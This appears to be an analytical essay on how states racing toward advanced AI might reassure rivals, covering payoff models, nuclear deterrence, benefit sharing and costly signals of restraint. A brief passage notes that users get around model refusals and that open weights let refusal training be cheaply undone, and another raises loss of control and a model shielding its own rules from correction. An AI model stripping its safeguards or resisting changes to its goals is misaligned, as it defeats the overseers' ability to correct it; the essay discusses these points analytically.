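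| No programme, or one that has stopped | Before the rival's own programme gathers momentum | The rival government and its inspectors | Access to the places where the rival suspects secret work |

A government should also decide its publication policy before it knows whether the next result will be favorable. If it publishes test scores only when it is far ahead, a rival will take silence as a sign that the race is close. Publishing on a fixed schedule avoids this, but it commits the government to releasing results that show a close race as well. In a highly decisive race, it may be safer never to start publishing.

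## How to persuade a rival that winning brings limited gains

A leader can lower the stakes of losing for a laggard by arguing that the technology will not let anyone dominate a rival, or by promising the loser a share of the benefits. The laggard's own scientists can at least partly check the argument, but nobody can yet check whether the leader will keep the promise.

### How the size of the prize changes the choice

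The earlier example had a clear leader (Δ = 0.2) and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If a catastrophe would harm each state twice as much as a safe win would benefit it (C = 2), the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard's choice depends on the winner's advantage, W.

When the leader has paused, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. A win is worth W more than a safe loss, so the better odds add 0.258 × W to the laggard's expected payoff. Racing also carries a 5.7 percent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe is 3 points worse than a safe win, so this risk subtracts 0.170 from the expected payoff. The laggard therefore races if W is above about 0.66.

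| Winner's advantage, W | Value of a safe loss | Laggard's payoff from pausing | Laggard's payoff from racing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | Races |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Races |
| 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.42 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | Pauses |

The technology is equally dangerous in every row, and only the value of losing changes. Lowering W from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect on the laggard's choice as raising C from 2 to 5. A leader whose rival dismisses warnings about catastrophe may therefore do better to argue that winning brings limited gains.

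Persuading the laggard that winning brings limited gains works only if it thinks the leader is pausing. The laggard pauses against a racing leader only if W is below about 0.17. At W = 0.5, it would get 0.18 from racing and 0.15 from pausing. So a leader that races while playing down the prize probably won't get its rival to pause, even if the rival half believes it.

### Why AI may not cancel nuclear deterrence

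How much a nuclear-armed state could lose if its rival wins the race depends largely on whether AI could make its nuclear weapons useless. In the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks this is unlikely.

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

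To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. The attacker would have to carry out thousands of uncertain steps without ever having rehearsed them under real conditions. If 1,000 independent steps all had to succeed and each had a 99.9 percent chance, the whole operation would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could estimate the real odds reliably. A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

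A perfect defence looks even harder to build, because the other side has cheap ways around it. It can add decoys or use missiles that change course at random. It can also attack without missiles. Smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into well-guarded countries, and Fearon sees no reason why a state couldn't bring in small nuclear devices the same way. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal and China could use Lake Qinghai.

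The argument has limits, some of which Fearon points out himself. It would fail if AI could control people's minds. AI might also help a state seize marginal territory or temporarily paralyse an enemy's military communications. Some of the countermeasures that would preserve deterrence are frightening, such as rivals hiding bombs in each other's cities. The argument is also much less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

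Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the scepticism to conventional war. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and nets. Equipment doesn't last long under modern firepower, so even an army run by AGI would depend on how fast factories could replace its losses. Winning battles may also not be enough to achieve political goals. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

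### The case for a decisive advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes seriously the possibility that winning brings large gains, and distinguishes two kinds. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset deterrence too, for example by revealing the location of every submarine and mobile launcher or by stopping every missile.

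Their argument depends more on the speed of invention than on any one weapon. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival that needed five years to build new submarines might be too late.

But the leader would also have to build things. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions. A sudden lead in AI is therefore most dangerous where software alone can do the damage, so cyber operations are the best early test of the two views.

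Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for subnuclear dominance. The vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found showed that one developer could suddenly hold many potential ways into other countries' systems. Weisiger had already named cyber operations as the area where AGI was most likely to outperform humans by a wide margin. He expected air gaps, which separate critical systems from outside networks, to limit the damage. Air gaps are a real obstacle, but the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities even though the target computers were not connected to the internet.

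The episode also shows how an advantage can shrink once defenders repair the flaws. A flaw in common software gives an attacker far less than control of a nuclear arsenal. Nothing disclosed about Mythos suggests that AI can find every submarine at once.

The evidence on speed is mixed too. Rendall and colleagues think the self-reinforcing cycle of AI research may already be in its early stages, because coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI. But openly released models have been catching up with the best closed ones within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that no single advance will be decisive, and that a state might have to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals. It would also have to keep its models from being stolen. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and stopping the most capable state spies requires level 5.

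They also object that a state is most likely to lose control of its AI during a very fast intelligence explosion, and that a state that loses control would not dominate anyone. In the payoff table at the start, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. If the rival holds back, racing is then no better than holding back too.

A nuclear-armed laggard that lost the race could suffer badly, particularly from cyberattacks, but it would probably still be able to deter an invasion. That puts W below 1. No one knows whether it is below 0.66, and 0.66 is only the threshold in one example. For a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, W could be close to 1.

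### Why a rival may not believe the leader

Even if Fearon is right, a laggard that disagrees with him will behave as if W were 1. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI more than on what it can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says foreign governments fear "trampling", in which the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival. Such governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis even when the fear is unjustified.

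A rival can also underestimate the gains from winning. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. If the leading state keeps assuring such a rival that it won't be dominated, the rival may only start to fear that it will be.

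When the laggard is afraid, the leader's assurances alone give it little reason to believe that winning brings limited gains. In the worked case, persuading the laggard to pause raises the leader's chance of winning from 62 to 88 percent. A leader that planned to dominate its rival would therefore have a strong reason to say that winning hardly matters.

American words and spending also suggest that winning would bring large gains. The Pentagon has asked for tens of billions of dollars for unmanned systems, and President Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Mueller expects foreign audiences to seize on whatever fits their existing suspicions,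 and to believe actions over words when the two conflict. He also warns that restraint may not quickly improve a state's reputation.

He advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military potential. That is sensible but difficult for a government that needs the same claims to get money from its legislature.

The leader might be more convincing if it claimed only that advanced AI won't allow anyone to disarm or conquer a nuclear power. The rival won't believe that AI is worth little while companies and governments are investing heavily in it. The narrower claim could be true even if AI is enormously valuable. The leader can therefore make it while spending on data centres, but a crash programme to track the rival's submarines would contradict it.

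### Evidence that does not depend on trust

Scientists from both countries could jointly study whether any system could find all of a state's mobile launchers, or stop a large attack that included decoys. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable. A rival can check such an argument without trusting the person who makes it.

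The result would be only as reliable as its assumptions, though, and the scientists would have to avoid revealing where real weapons are hidden. They might also find that a deterrent was more vulnerable than its owner thought. That would raise W in the short run, but the study would be convincing only if such a finding were possible.

**Survivable deterrents.** A laggard can lower its own W by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. For a nuclear power, this is the most reliable option because it doesn't depend on trusting the leader. The leader can help by not threatening those forces. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems" to remove incentives to strike first. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists also value mutual vulnerability.

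The United States later withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences. Fearon thinks the withdrawal and Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Today's equivalent of the 1990 agreement might limit missile defence and the use of AI to hunt submarines. Such limits would keep the leader vulnerable, which some governments would find hard to defend to their own voters.

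### Sharing the benefits

Tan gives a formal account of how sharing could stop a race. Let S be the second state's share of the prize, V the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe and I the cost of deploying it. A state gains by going first if

(1 − 2S) × π × V > I

With an equal split, S is one half and the left side is zero, so nobody has a reason to hurry. A smaller share can be enough. Tan derives the share at which neither state would deploy AGI until the expected benefits to both outweighed the costs, including the expected damage to both:

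S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where D is the damage a disaster would do to each state. If π = 0.85, D = 2 and I = 0.1, the loser must get about 43 percent.

In the worked case of a laggard facing a paused leader, the shares needed are lower than in Tan's example because this laggard can reduce the risk of disaster by waiting. In Tan's model the risk is the same either way, so sharing has to provide the entire incentive. If only the leader is bound to share, it must offer 34 percent of the value of a safe win to bring W down to 0.66. If the agreement binds whichever state wins, about 19 percent is enough, because the laggard would also have to give up part of its own prize.

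Sharing the gains could also make disclosure safer. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while AGI is still distant. But near the end, a laggard that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. A guaranteed share of the gains would give the laggard a reason not to deploy it.

Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that would redistribute the gains from AGI after somebody had won. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share them, and whether any promise could bind it is a separate problem. The promise is easiest to believe if the winner will not be able to dominate, so persuading a rival that the gains will be shared depends partly on persuading it that the winner will not dominate.

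The leader could start sharing the benefits of AI before anyone wins. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, and he mentions joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese firms as possibilities. A laggard that already received medicines, computing time or access to models would have something to lose by racing. Access to models might also help it catch up, so the leader would probably prefer to share the products of AI than the means of making it.

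Offering money may not work, however, because a share of the profits will do little to reassure a government that fears for its survival. A very generous offer also shows the laggard how much the leader expects to gain.

### The Manhattan Trap

Another approach is to accept that the gains from winning are enormous but argue that nobody can safely obtain them. Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing must, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

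The first is war. If losing would put a state at its rival's mercy, it has good reason to attack the rival's project before it is finished. The leader could escape this danger if the laggard didn't understand what was coming, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that size would be very hard to hide. Or the laggard might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to attack.

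The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. It would also have to improve very fast to get ahead of every rival, which would leave its developers little time to work out how to control it.

Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their own country. An American project to defend democracy could give a few officials or executives power that no court or election could restrain.

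Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, a game like the coffee-shop example, where each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be enough. But if racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The argument therefore depends on the claim that winning is nearly as bad as losing.

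Another example shows how the trap can fail. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the United States lowers its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10 percent.

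Tan's argument that a shared disaster deters nobody once a race is under way is a more serious problem for Katzke and Futerman. They agree that racing is the best response to racing, so their argument is more useful for preventing a race than for stopping one. Tan also finds that fear of disaster can make a state race faster if it considers itself the more careful one. If a state thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance, then with a disaster cost of D = 2, going first is worth an extra 0.2. This "saviour premium" grows with the cost of the disaster. If both states think they are the careful one, warnings about catastrophe could push both to hurry.

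The danger of war may also be overstated. Mueller argues that major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because the harm they would do is so obvious. He worries more about small or deniable attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a bid for monopoly would provoke rivals, but they don't expect a voluntary halt to hold, because militaries want the same capabilities that make AI hazardous, so they rely on threats of sabotage instead.

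If Fearon is right, the first assumption is false, so the trap no longer applies and states lose their main reason to race to superintelligence. They would still compete for wealth and subnuclear advantages, and the trap gives them no reason to stop competing for these.

A leader has to suit its argument to its rival. Telling a laggard that superintelligence would be both decisive and deadly may raise its estimate of C, but may also raise its estimate of W. In the worked case, a laggard that believes the winner takes everything pauses only if C is above 3.56, while one that puts W at 0.5 pauses once C is above 1.28. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is best kept for a rival already convinced that AI will bring dominance, because its estimate of W is already high.

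## How a leader can make a promise of restraint believable

A leader may sincerely intend to leave its rival alone after winning, but the rival has to decide before the race ends whether to believe that, because afterwards it may be unable to respond. RUSI, a British defence institute, quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on why even threats depend on promises: "One more step and I shoot" deters an opponent only if the opponent also believes "And if you stop, I won't".

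*Demonstrating Restraint* uses "restraint" to mean not threatening rivals' survival, even if advanced AI made that easy. A restrained state could still build the technology, grow richer and defend itself, so it would promise much less than a pause or an equal share of the profits.

### When honesty is not enough

War destroys part of what states fight over, so both could usually do better by reaching a bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows why they may fail to reach one even if each knows everything about the other's strength and aims.

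Suppose a war over some territory would destroy 20 percent of its value. The leader has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so the laggard can expect 40 percent of what remains, or 32 percent of the original value, by attacking now. A new technology will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent. The leader could then expect 72 percent by fighting and would not accept less, so it can credibly promise the laggard at most 28 percent. Because this is less than 32 percent, the laggard attacks now. Both would be better off if the leader could bind itself to hand over 40 percent.

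If the leader's chance of winning were going to rise only to 80 percent, it could credibly promise the laggard 36 percent, and the laggard would wait. Large, rapid shifts in power make the promise worthless. A slower shift also gives the leader more time to make concessions while it still needs to.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies this reasoning to superintelligence. Countries normally punish a treaty violation by cutting trade or military cooperation with the violator, but they could not punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks rivals might accept, and even welcome, another country's superintelligence if that country could guarantee not to use it against them.

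More information does not always help. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims. A few days earlier, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". To reassure its rival, a leader has to show that it does not want to dominate, or make sure that it would not even if it wanted to.

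### The signalling game

*Demonstrating Restraint* adapts earlier models of crises to this problem. The game has four steps:

1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive. The leader knows which it is, and the rival knows only the odds.
2. The leader sends a signal, which may cost it something.
3. The rival sees the signal, then either attacks to stop the leader's programme or accepts the risk.
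4. If the rival has not attacked, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the signals work. Peace without exploitation is worth 0 to the leader. Exploiting its dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and −10 to a restrained one. An attack reduces either type's payoff by 50.

If the signal is free, both types promise restraint. The promise is then cheap talk, and the rival learns nothing from it.

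### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. A state can sink costs by bearing them now, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more by separating when the state bears the cost from whether its conduct affects that cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does its conduct change the cost? | Example with a threat | Example with a promise of restraint |
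|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops | Paying for research on AI that respects treaties |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | Committing to fund that research every year |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public vow to defend an ally | A public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly | A deposit that it gets back if it does not exploit its dominance |

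Real signals often combine several of these. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade that could have cost money and risked war for months. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo, which would have reduced casualties if fighting broke out.

Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults, who read about one unnamed country threatening another over territory. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the threat more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs made it more credible even when the cost was low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, but the participants were judging a threat to fight, and nobody has comparable experience of a state getting its money back for leaving a rival alone.

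### Why spending money does not prove restraint

Suppose the rival attacks any leader that refuses to send the signal and spares any that sends it. The table shows what each type of leader then does.

| Cost of the signal | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| 40, whatever the leader does later | Pays and keeps its word (−40) | Pays, then exploits its dominance (+60) |
| 120, whatever the leader does later | Refuses and suffers an attack (−50) | Pays, then exploits its dominance (−20) |
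| 40, only if it exploits its dominance | Keeps its word (0) | Exploits its dominance (+60) |
| 120, only if it exploits its dominance | Keeps its word (0) | Keeps its word (0) |

A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 50 to avoid an attack. An aggressive leader would accept up to 150, because avoiding the attack also gives it the chance to dominate. Accepting a loss of up to 50 therefore doesn't show restraint, since either kind of leader would do it. Accepting a loss between 50 and 150 would show that the leader is aggressive, since a restrained one would refuse.

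Installment costs fail for the same reason. A state may also stop incurring them, as Quek points out, so some other penalty has to make it continue.

If a penalty falls only on exploitation and is above 100, an aggressive leader does better by keeping its word, so the rival is safe. But the rival cannot tell from the signal which type it faces, because both types send it and behave the same way.

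A penalty could reveal the leader's type only if it were at least 150 and an aggressive leader would lose at least 50 by leaving its dominance unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. Such a leader would rather fight now than promise restraint. But the rival does not usually need to know the leader's type if the penalty is large enough to make both types keep the promise.

A deposit of more than 100 has the same effect as the penalty, except that the leader pays it first. In the model, a leader that deposits 120 loses 170 in total if the rival attacks anyway, so it will not want to pay until it has some reason to think the rival will be satisfied.

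### Dominance changes the costs and the leader

These calculations assume that the penalty will hurt the leader as much after it has won as it would today. It may not, and *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem. If advanced AI made the leader's economy ten times larger, a fine that once seemed enormous might hardly matter. The leader might also no longer need anything from foreign governments, so their disapproval would matter less too.

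Voters are not a dependable substitute, since they may forgive a broken promise to an adversary. The paper does cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that the prospect of a damaged reputation can make assurances more credible. A dominant state might also prefer being admired to ruling by force. But the survey was about ordinary disputes, so it is weak evidence of how a government would act if offered permanent supremacy.

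The other obstacle is that intentions change. A restrained government can lose an election, and its members may become more ambitious when dominance is within reach. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader subjugated it and 30 if it attacked first. Even if the leader is certain to become dominant and is known to be restrained today, the rival will attack if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the leader will later turn aggressive. If that chance is 10 percent a year, a promise would reassure the rival for three years but not four.

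A large enough penalty would still work after a change of government, because it restrains even an aggressive leader. It would fail if the new government wanted dominance much more than anyone had expected. A signal that only reveals the present government's character would not restrain the next one.

### Why uncertainty helps

A rival that is certain the leader will win needs strong guarantees, but few governments are that certain. Suppose the rival again stands to lose 100 from subjugation and 30 from war, but thinks the leader has only a 40 percent chance of becoming dominant. If it accepts the risk, its expected loss is 40 times the probability that the leader is aggressive, so it attacks only if it thinks that probability is above 75 percent.

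In general, the rival attacks if the chance of aggression is above

cost of war / (chance of dominance × cost of subjugation)

| Chance that the leader becomes dominant | The rival attacks if it thinks the leader is aggressive with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 30% or less | Never |

Informed people disagree about the first column. Delaney gives a country that alone develops superintelligence a better than 50 percent chance of a decisive advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was under 10 percent. With these costs, a government that accepted the reader's estimate would never attack, however aggressive it thought the leader was.

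The formula assumes that an attack would certainly work. If the attack had only an 80 percent chance of stopping the leader, the rival would need to be about 94 percent sure of aggression to justify attacking in the 40 percent case.

Uncertainty also makes weaker penalties useful. Suppose the rival thinks the leader is 85 percent likely to be aggressive, and that an aggressive leader is equally likely to value dominance at any figure from 0 to 200. If the leader is certain to become dominant, it needs a penalty of about 130 to bring the chance of exploitation below 30 percent. If it has a 40 percent chance of becoming dominant, a penalty of about 24 is enough to bring the chance of exploitation below 75 percent, and several modest measures might add up to a penalty of that size.

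The promise may also not have to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to believe in the leader's restraint for only that long, though ten years is still longer than two American presidential terms.

### Building trust in stages

The game above has one signal and one decision, but states can test each other on smaller matters first. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) found that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

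*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a two-round version. Each state cooperates or cheats on a minor issue, sees what the other did, and then chooses again on a major one. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a cooperative partner. For a hostile state, these payoffs are reversed. A state of either type gets −1 if it cooperates and the other cheats, and 0 if both cheat.

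If the minor matter is too trivial, a hostile state will cooperate on it in order to cheat later, and if it is too important, a benign state will not risk cooperating. With these payoffs, good behaviour in the first round proves good intentions only if the stakes fall within the following range.

| Each state's initial belief that the other is benign | Smallest useful first-round stakes, as a share of the second round | Largest |
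|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 150% |

A leader can build trust in stages by keeping its word on small matters before larger ones. Some range of stage sizes always works, even between states that hardly trust each other. But if the last stage decides whether one state may dominate the other, few earlier agreements will be worth even 20 percent as much. An aggressive leader could also keep its word about visas, hotlines or chip sales, because it would give up little that it wants. Stages are more promising for military AI, where states can limit one class of weapon before moving on to a slightly more important one.

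Yoder and Haynes also had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd's theory predicts, benign players identified each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation harder even with suitable stakes. Government officials might do better than laboratory players, but they have more to lose from trusting the wrong state.

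### Measures a leader could take

*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes measures for the United States, though many would suit any leader. The measures differ in what they show and in how much a rival can check.

| Measure | What it would show | What the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | What current officials want, and whether that changes | Whether officials are consistent over time |
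| Sovereignty rules for AI models | That turning AI against a rival would require breaking or changing the rules | The published rules, but not every model in use |
| Limits built into chips | That AI on those chips lacks certain dangerous abilities | The chips it can inspect |
| Legal checks on the use of force | That one leader could not easily order a first strike alone | Laws and public votes, but not secret notices |
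| Escrow | That exploitation would cost the leader something valuable | Who holds the assets |
| Weapons that can only defend | That part of the arsenal cannot strike first | The weapons, if the leader permits inspection |

#### Diplomacy

Private assurances give a rival little reason to trust the leader, because the leader could offer them whether or not it meant them. Regular meetings are more useful than a single declaration because they give the rival fresh evidence about whether the leader's aims are changing. They also let the leader find out whether the rival believes it. Without these meetings, the leader might not learn that its promises had failed until the rival attacked.

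Officials can also point to benefits the rival would share, such as cures for diseases. This might make the leader's success look less threatening, but it does not show what the leader would do in a dispute.

#### Rules for AI models

A model specification sets out how a developer wants an AI system to behave. A government could ask developers to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their specifications, so that their models would refuse to help plan an attack that threatens a rival's survival. It could also require a public procedure for changing this rule, audits of any model version without the rule, and strict limits on who may use such a version. Delaney similarly suggests a superintelligence that is unwilling to help its own country disempower others.

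Publishing the rule would constrain the government a little, because removing it would attract attention, but misuse would still be possible. Users have often found ways to get AI systems to do things their developers forbade. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can for little money undo much of the training that makes it refuse. A model that obeyed the rule might also help build a successor that did not.

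Developers could try to make the rule permanent, so that each model refused to help build any successor without it. This would conflict with safety, because developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals if they discover a mistake, and a model that protects one rule from change may also protect a bad one.

#### Limits built into chips

Some researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms that would make AI chips enforce agreed limits on the systems they run. A leader could use them to keep its AI from gaining abilities particularly useful for dominating a rival, such as designing weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks.

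A physical limit could be more convincing than a written rule, but Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the idea, wrote in 2025 that the technology might take "several years" to develop. It would also be hard to decide what the limit should forbid. An AI system with no military skills could still speed up research in physics or biology, and the leader could turn the results into weapons. Forbidding all such research would lose much of the value of advanced AI.

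#### Legal and institutional checks

The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without its approval. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who does this to report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers have argued that some operations, such as the 2011 air strikes in Libya, do not count as hostilities.

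Congress could require consultation before any first strike, nuclear or not, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill that did not pass defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might take minutes and involve no soldiers, so a similar definition could exclude it.

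The gap is even larger for secret operations. A president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight senior members, or give no advance notice and explain later "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a deadline. It could also stop the Defense Department from exempting secret AI-derived weapons from normal reports to Congress.

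Such laws make it harder for one person to exploit dominance in secret, but they offer less protection if Congress also wants to exploit it. They may also alarm the rival, who could take a new law on AI-derived superweapons as a sign that somebody expects to build them. Appointing officials with a long record of respecting other states' sovereignty is less likely to alarm the rival, but those officials can leave or change their minds.

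#### Escrow

The leader could deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost. In theory, the states could make the deposit as large as necessary.

If the leader got its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive one would wait until then to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests using AI chips instead of money. The leader would keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over, and use them remotely as long as it kept its word. If it attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. Chips might also keep their value better than money as AI became more important, although a dominant leader might soon be able to replace them.

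The leader might try to take the deposit back by force. If it had a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the expected penalty from a deposit worth 150 would be only 75, which would not deter a leader that valued exploitation at 100. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips as soon as it detected an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once.

Domestic support for a deposit that size would be very difficult to win. The deposit would also make the leader dependent on the host, which might threaten to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute. According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

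A deposit with a time limit could still help. If the leader could not get it back until several years after reaching an agreed level of AI capability, the rival would have those years to catch up or negotiate.

#### Weapons that can only defend

In 1986, Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that allow them to fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these locks constrain individual officers, not the state that owns the weapons.

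An active shield would have to recognise an attack correctly even when people were trying to fool it. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock the shield and strike first, while the rival might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A simpler rule, such as a lock that disables a missile if it enters a certain country's airspace, would be harder to fool because it depends only on the missile's location.

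The leader could share the shields with its rival, which could then study them and use them to protect itself, but might also learn how to defeat them. Whether or not they were shared, the shields would reassure the rival only if they made up a large part of the leader's arsenal and the rival could tell that the leader was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

A leader could also accept an automatic penalty for breaking its promise. For example, a switch could cut power to its military data centres if sensors detected that it had struck first. But the rival would then have a reason to fake the evidence. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a milder version, in which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar way to stop the penalty would protect the leader from false alarms,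 but might also let an aggressive leader escape it.

### What a rival can verify

*Demonstrating Restraint* draws on a 2025 study of AI verification by Baker, Kulp and colleagues to divide the problem into two claims that the rival has to believe. The first is that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help to subjugate it. The second is that there are no other highly capable systems.

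To check the first claim, the rival would need to test what the model can do and what it refuses to do. It would then need proof that the model in use was the one it had tested, and that nobody had removed the refusals since. The technology for this is at an early stage, and it is especially difficult to use if the leader wants to hide how it built the model.

Checking the second claim means searching for something that may not exist. The most practical approach is to track computing power. Delaney notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images and public records, but can hardly tell what software it is running. A full count of the leader's chips would therefore limit how large a secret project could be, but it wouldn't show what the known data centres were doing.

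Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military AI is also hard to verify because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look at both. They say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems distinguishable, such as with special hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets. Such an agreement would help inspectors count the military systems a state declared, but would not stop the state from using a civilian system to plan an attack.

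For now, a rival can verify facts about the leader's situation more easily than facts about its AI. For example, it can read a law or confirm how many chips a third country holds. A leader that wants to be believed soon would therefore gain more from such measures than from guaranteeing how its models will behave.

Delaney suggests that AI might eventually provide reliable lie detection, which would let leaders prove that they mean to keep a treaty. A test would show only what those leaders intended on the day they took it, however, and their successors might intend something else.

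### Does reassurance invite exploitation?

Some international relations scholars, known as offensive realists, argue that states cannot safely trust each other. They reason that even a benign state will avoid restraint that makes it vulnerable, while a hostile state will imitate restraint that requires little risk or sacrifice until it has a better chance to attack. Kydd's model shows that this conclusion does not follow for perfectly rational states, but the laboratory results suggest that suspicion can persist anyway.

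The danger depends on what the leader gives up. A penalty for subjugating a rival harms the leader only if it subjugates one, so accepting the penalty does not slow its research or weaken its defences. Chips held abroad are different because the leader needs them every day. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, raises the possibility that the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack in order to reassure China. He notes the conflict: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." It would also be difficult, since the infrastructure is large, has many spare parts and belongs to several private companies.

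Other precautions make a leader harder to exploit without making it more threatening, such as being able to identify who carried out a cyberattack or to restore a damaged data centre quickly. A leader with limited resources should strengthen these defences before it makes itself vulnerable.

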